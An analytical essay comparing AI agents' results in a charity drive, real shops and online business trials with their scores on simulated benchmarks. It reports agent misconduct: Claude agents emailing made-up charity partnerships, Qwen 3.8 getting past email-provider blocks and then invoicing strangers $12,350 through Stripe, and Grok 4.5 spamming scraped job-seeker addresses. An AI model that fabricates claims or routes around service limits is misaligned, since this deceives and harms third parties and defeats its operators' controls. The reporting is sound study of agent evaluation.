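*More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes the drop in donations mainly to a smaller and less involved audience. Viewers had been the main source of donations in 2025, when they could talk to the agents and see them respond. In 2026 they could no longer write in the chat, and the few who wanted to help had to reach the agents in other ways. AI agents had also become common at work, so a fundraiser run by them was less of a novelty. These changes explain the loss of donors well, and people who feel less involved may also give less.

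A few large gifts could explain much of the rest, though, because with so few donors, one generous person can change the result more than a better model can. If 24 of the 26 donors in 2025 had given $30 each, the other two would have had to give $632 each to reach the same total. AI Digest could check for large gifts in the list of donations.

The agents also had less freedom to approach people. They needed staff approval to contact strangers or post on websites meant for humans, and they got it only if the message offered the recipient substantial value. This resembles the check that Willison wants for outgoing messages from AI-run businesses. AI Digest had good reason to require approval, because in late 2025 Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails for other projects, most of them with made-up claims, such as partnerships with charities that did not exist. Only dozens reached anyone,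 because the rest went to invalid addresses.

The rule slowed the drive down. *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026) reports that several requests were still waiting for a decision. A fault in the new approval tool had also lost all the requests from its first day. Some of the banned messages might have brought in donations, but they might equally have annoyed people and damaged the charity's reputation, a harm the total raised doesn't reflect.

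The agents directed most of their promotion at other AIs, which they could contact without approval. Claude Opus joined ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, and wrote 187,270 of its 187,460 comments. This was partly a habit from the week before the drive, when the agents had been talking to other agents online. One donation came jointly from another Claude agent and the man it worked for, who had met the Village's agents through that project. But an agent usually has no money of its own, so this was a poor way to find donors. The approval rule may have encouraged the agents to focus on other AIs, but they chose to write that many comments.

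Their work on human social media was also weaker. GPT-5.4 gained barely ten Twitter followers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gained hundreds in 2025. GPT-5.4 also repeatedly searched the Village's history to see what had been going on, which Tekofsky compares to refreshing a mailbox to avoid being given work.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, noticed that the agents were repeating themselves on these sites and made a note to avoid certain threads. When it later shortened its memory, it rewrote the note as a warning that the threads could cause a "context collapse within the simulation". The advice was still sound, but the reason given for it no longer made sense. The agent could easily have lost useful information in the same way.

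The newer models were not necessarily worse fundraisers overall. They built more and needed less help with computers, but they had a smaller audience, a stricter rule and a different charity. Tekofsky also points out that only one fundraiser could be the first run by AI. A fairer test would run old and new models at the same time, with equal audiences and the same rules. Still, the newer agents' choice of audience was a mistake that the changed conditions don't fully excuse.

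### Did donors give to the charity or to the agents?

Many donors probably gave because they liked the agents or the experiment. In messages on the 2026 donation page, one called the agents "precious", another wrote "Anything that thinks is my brother", and a third sent them a poem. Two others praised the charity or the cause, but also the experiment. People who leave messages may be more attached to the agents than those who give silently, so the messages may not represent the views of all 17 donors. AI Digest did not ask the donors in the first drive why they gave.

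In the merchandise contest, one customer bought an extra-small T-shirt from an agent's shop, knowing it wouldn't fit, because it was the only size on offer. Someone who only wanted a T-shirt would have gone elsewhere, so people were also paying partly for the novelty of the seller here, as they did at Andon Market.

But human fundraisers rely on sympathy too. People sponsor a friend's marathon because they like the friend, and few compare the charity with others first. The charity can spend the money whatever the donor's motive, and winning people's affection is a legitimate fundraising skill. Sonnet won some of that affection itself by posting regularly and answering questions.

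Sympathy matters more when the drives are used as evidence of what agents can do. AI Digest provided an audience by broadcasting the agents' work, and a charity using the same models without one could not expect $76 from each donor. Curiosity also tends to fade, though it lasted through the first drive. The agents raised $300 in the first week and an average of about $380 a week after that, perhaps because new viewers kept arriving. Donations may have fallen in 2026 because the novelty had worn off, but the closed chat and the approval rule would also have reduced them.

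Some donors may also have been planning to give anyway. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum already take an interest in effective charities, and one who gave $50 through the agents' page might otherwise have given it directly. In that case the donation was not new money. AI Digest could test the effect of sympathy by showing half of the visitors to a donation page an appeal from the agents and the other half the same appeal from a human volunteer. To find out how much new money the agents brought in, it would also have to ask donors what they would have given without the drive.

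## How far simulated results carry over to real commerce

A simulated year on Vending-Bench 2 costs a few hundred dollars in model usage, while a lease on a shop costs tens of thousands. If a good simulated score reliably predicted success in a real business, there would be no need to rent a shop to test a model. The most direct check is to compare the results of models that have run both simulated and real businesses.

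### The same models in both settings

The table lists five models with results from both simulated and real commerce. GPT-5.6 Sol's real results come from two online experiments by Bottleneck Labs. In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the model had 24 hours to promote an iPhone app that already had 61 users. The app gained five more users and no new revenue. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the model was one of seven agents that each had $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as they could.

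| Model | Vending-Bench 2 average | Real business | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $3,839 | Anthropic's office shop, late 2025 | Few weeks at a loss |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $3,839 | Wall Street Journal newsroom | Cut every price to zero |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $7,204 | Andon Market, at its opening | Sales below the rent |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Andon Café, from about June 2026 | Fewer than ten sales on most days in November |
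| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Two online trials | No revenue |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | Five online businesses | 11 sales, average loss of $203 |

The models with the highest simulated scores sold almost nothing, and the one with the lowest score ran a shop that usually made money. The newer models had harder jobs, though, so this doesn't mean that a high score predicts failure. Sonnet 4.5 sold snacks to people who worked in the building, while Fable 5.2 had to find strangers on the internet within 77 hours. Petersson explained in a 2026 conference talk that Andon Labs moved on to a café partly because vending machines had become too easy.

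The shops also changed models partway through, so their results can be only loosely matched to any one model. Anthropic started the second phase with Sonnet 4.0 and later switched to Sonnet 4.5. It released Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025 and published the shop's results on 18 December, so the newer model ran the shop for at most 80 days. Saporiti confirms in *Andon Market, the shop run by an artificial intelligence* that Sonnet 4.6 ran the street shop when it opened. By 22 June, though, the shop had moved to Opus 4.7 and then Opus 4.8, according to the accounts Petersson showed in his talk. Its total sales up to then, $17,194, were therefore made under three models.

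These results can't give a useful correlation between simulated and real performance. Two data points always lie on a straight line, so the two Sonnet models alone would give a correlation of exactly 1 or –1 whatever their shops had earned. Using all five models would require a common measure, and an office shop's weekly margin can't be fairly put on the same scale as an online business's three-day loss. A model also doesn't have a single real-world score that a simulation could predict. Sonnet 4.5 did well in one real setting and terribly in another within the same few months, mainly because the customers behaved differently.

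The online businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench allow a fairer comparison because all three models had the same tools, starting money and rules. Andon Labs ranks the models by average profit.

| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

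GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. Faisal reports that it spent just $65 per business on advertising, and an agent that spent nothing would have beaten it. Fable 5.2 was clearly the best at finding customers. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, which are related to other models in the experiment, both score far above Fable 5.2 on Vending-Bench 2, so the simulation may not measure whatever helped Fable 5.2 find customers. But those two models were not themselves tested here, and 11 sales is a small sample.

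Andon Market may offer a better test, because both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 have run the shop, and Opus 4.8 earned much less in the simulation. According to Petersson, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Opus 4.8 that it had removed a part of the training meant to develop business skills, which could explain the drop without any difference in memory. If he is right, the shop should also have done worse after the switch to Opus 4.8. Andon Labs could check this in its daily figures, although fading publicity could also have caused a decline.

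Agents' habits seem to carry over better than their scores. In the first simulation, o3-mini skipped from day to day without restocking. Bottleneck Labs found that almost all of the seven agents with $300 chose to sleep for most of their 72 hours, and one, Muse, slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Waiting for replies can be sensible, but an agent with no customers and three days to find some could use the time better.

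### What the simulation leaves out

Andon Labs designed Vending-Bench 2 after months of running real machines, and added hard bargaining by suppliers, fraud, late deliveries and demands for refunds. Much of what has troubled the real businesses is still missing from its published rules:

| Missing from the simulation | What happened in a real business |
|---|---|
| Finding customers | Seven online agents attracted 11 genuine visitors between them |
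| Customers who haggle or lie before buying | The café's agent accepted a made-up 99% discount |
| Food that spoils | The café alternated between too much bread and none |
| Physical limits | The café's agent bought eggs for a kitchen with no stove |
| Permits and proof of identity | Andon Market went months without a sign |
| Staff | An employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts |
| Mistakes that outlast the run | Strangers received bills for work they hadn't ordered |

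Finding customers is probably the most important of these. In the first simulation, an agent that stocked popular drinks at reasonable prices was sure to sell some. Most new businesses start with no customers, and skill at pricing and restocking earns them nothing until they find some. The seven agents that Bottleneck Labs tested sent 2,797 emails and won no customers. The only revenue was $5 that one agent paid itself.

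An agent also has to find out about demand it has never seen. Andon Labs once asked GPT-5.5 to justify the café's opening hours. It analysed its sales and concluded that the current hours were the best because it had no sales outside them, even though the café had never been open at other times. An agent with a vending machine doesn't have to choose opening hours, but it could make a similar mistake by deciding that nobody wants a product it has never stocked.

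The customers in Vending-Bench 2 can complain, but they don't negotiate. When someone wrote to the café claiming to have been given a 99% discount, Gemini told them to ask a barista to apply it at the till. GPT-5.5 was much harder to fool, but it also turned down a visitor who offered to promote the café to 17,000 followers for something free. Petersson thinks that offer was probably worth accepting. He may well be right even if only a few of the followers were real, because a free coffee costs little. Telling a good offer from a trick is a large part of dealing with customers, and an agent can score well on Vending-Bench 2 without being able to do it.

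The last row of the table matters most to people outside the experiment. Qwen 3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, set up a service that checked software projects for problems. It advertised by email until its provider's limits stopped it, then bought a second email service and was blocked there too. It then sent strangers 50 invoices totaling $12,350 through the payment company Stripe, reasoning that Stripe would deliver them. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses from job seekers' posts on Hacker News, and one recipient complained publicly of getting about three messages a day. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and voided the invoices. Researchers can delete a simulated run and start again with $500, but they can't undo emails that strangers have already read.

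The vending machine simulation also doesn't measure some things agents do well, such as hiring staff. Lichtenberg reports that the café even passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities.

### What the agents got for free

Real trials can also make agents look better than they are, because the organisers provide things that a new business would have to buy or earn. Every shop has staff, so human help inflates the results only if the shop doesn't pay for it.

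| | Anthropic's office shop | Andon Market | AI Village's first charity drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | Anthropic | Andon Labs signed the lease | None needed |
| Starting money | In an account kept by Andon Labs | $100,000 from Andon Labs | None needed |
| Legal identity | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | AI Digest for accounts, JustGiving for payments |
| Human work | Andon Labs, partly for a fee, and Anthropic staff | Employees of Andon Labs | AI Digest staff and unpaid viewers |
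| Model usage | Anthropic and Andon Labs (split unknown) | $15,744 by 22 June | AI Digest, about $3,700 a month including infrastructure |
| Publicity | Curious colleagues | International press | AI Digest's live broadcast |

The office shop paid for some labour through a restocking fee. But Andon Labs reports that in August 2025 its staff were also reading almost every customer conversation at its machines, and the fee presumably didn't cover that.

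The street shop's accounts suggest a larger subsidy. On 22 June, Luna had $66,612 left. By the September accounts, its balance had fallen by about $4,600 while the shop took in another $7,800, so it had spent about $12,400. Rent for July and August would have been $15,000. Unless Andon Labs had paid in advance, someone other than Luna covered part of the rent, which fits what the lead employee told Axios. However, a note on the June accounts attributes one large drop in the balance to rent, so Luna paid at least some of the rent from its own balance.

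Newspaper coverage brought people to the café, but it also made demand hard to predict while Gemini was learning how much food to order. Gemini spent $15,000 with suppliers and made $9,000 in sales, a loss of about $6,000 before fixed costs. Results improved modestly after GPT-5.5 took over, but business was quieter by then, and Petersson cautions that the two periods differ too much for a clear comparison.

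### Where the profit disappears

The statement below covers Andon Market from 4 March to 22 June 2026. The sales and model usage figures are the ones Petersson showed. The other costs use the rates from the earlier break-even table: a 35% margin, $1,400 a week in wages and $7,500 a month in rent. They assume ten weeks of trading, with rent owed from 4 March.

| Item | Amount | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
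| Sales (512) | $17,194 | $17,194 |
| Cost of the goods sold (assumed) | –$11,176 | $6,018 |
| Model usage | –$15,744 | –$9,726 |
| Wages (assumed) | –$14,000 | –$23,726 |
| Rent (3.6 months) | –$27,000 | –$50,726 |

The shop made a profit of about $6,000 on its goods, but that disappears once it pays for its AI. Any one of the last three bills would exceed the profit on its own, since each is more than twice as large. Even if the shop had got every candle and book for free, it would have had only $1,450 left after paying for model usage, enough for about one week's wages.

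Some of the AI bill was for one-off work such as hiring and fitting out the shop, so these months may look worse than a normal period. A cheaper model could also reduce the bill. By Andon Labs' figures, a simulated year with GPT-6 Sol costs about an eighth as much as one with GPT-6 Astra. To leave any profit at this stage, Luna's usage would have to fall by a little over 60%, which seems achievable. But wages and rent won't fall with it, so a cheaper model can't make this shop profitable unless the shop also sells far more.

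The cost of AI usage hardly matters in the simulation. GPT-6 Astra used $810 of AI over a simulated year and ended with $15,515 in the bank. Luna spent $810 on AI in less than six days, in a real shop where the agents also have to answer the phone, message the staff and watch the cameras. AI costs were also a problem in the online trials, on a smaller scale. The seven agents tested by Bottleneck Labs used about $2,800 of AI while spending $360 on their businesses.

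### The case for real shops and the case for simulation

Andon Labs argues for testing agents in real businesses mainly because people do things no designer would think to simulate. In his interview with Latent Space, Backlund calls real customers "out of distribution", meaning unlike anything the agent was prepared for. The special orders in the office shop are an example. Anthropic also writes that simulations "only get you so far". Using a real shop also reduces the worry that a model is behaving differently because it has recognised a test.

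Simulation still lets researchers repeat runs under equal conditions, and a dishonest agent in a simulation harms nobody. It is also cheap. Six simulated years with GPT-6 Sol cost $624, less than three days of Andon Market's rent.

A simulated year also finishes sooner than a real one. This matters because Andon Labs' main business is testing models for AI companies before release, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. A shop that takes a year to produce a result is too slow for that. Luna ran on three models in less than four months, so the model managing a real shop is usually obsolete by the time the shop has produced enough data to judge it.

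Petersson proposes combining real businesses with simulations. Andon Labs copies a real business at a chosen moment, including everything the agent has read and written so far, and continues the copy as a simulation. This gives the agent a real history and lets the researchers replay the same moment repeatedly. Petersson reports that agents are much less likely to suspect they are in a simulation, especially in the first few steps.

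Andon Labs first tried this on one of its AI-run radio stations, where Gemini had played "Erika", a marching song of the Nazi-era German army, at a listener's request. The company replayed the request 25 times for each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in more than 90% of the trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did, though a model that plays the song about one time in ten could also go 25 trials without playing it.

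This works well for a single decision but is less useful for a whole year of trading, because everything after the copying is simulated, including the customers. One good use would be to replay the café's bread orders. Andon Labs knows what the café sold the next day, so it could score each model's order against actual sales, at least for days when the bread didn't run out.

### What a better study would need

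Two experiments from 2026 already have some of the necessary features.

| | Bottleneck Labs, seven models | Make Me a Million-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses per model | 1 | 5 |
| Starting money per business | $300 | $1,000 |
| Length | 72 hours | 77 hours |
| Unsolicited messages | Sent in bulk | Banned |
| Cost of model usage | Published | Left out of the profit figures |
| Businesses run by people | None | None |
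| Sales to customers | 0 | 12 |

Bottleneck Labs also published every message, action and piece of recorded reasoning, so outsiders can check its account. But it ran only one business per model, so a bad idea on the first morning can decide the result. Make Me a Million-Bench uses five businesses per model, which is better but still too few. Each model's results varied so widely that the $113 gap between the average losses of GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 could easily be due to chance. If that variation is typical, Andon Labs would need about 24 businesses per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

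Both experiments also need a comparison with people doing the same job. Most human founders would probably sell little or nothing in their first three days, so 12 sales from 15 businesses might be poor, normal or even good. Giving 24 people the same $1,000, tools and rules would be a fairly cheap way to find out.

A physical shop costs too much to copy 24 times, but two would allow a useful comparison. A person could manage one and an agent the other, and they could swap every three months. If the agent did worse in both places, the location could not be the reason. Each manager would inherit the other's stock and reputation, so the researchers would have to value the stock at each swap and perhaps ignore the first few weeks after it. Both shops should pay for everything they use, including rent, wages and either the human manager's salary or the AI.

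The researchers would also have to log every time someone helped the agent, how long it took and whether the agent had asked. Some help is routine, such as the company's review of the dismissal that Luna recommended, since many companies would also check a human shop manager's decision. Other help is a rescue, such as the board member's question that stopped Luna from reordering bottled water. The researchers could then report both the actual profit and an estimate of what it would have been without the rescues. For the office agent that sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, the two figures could differ by as much as $49,000.
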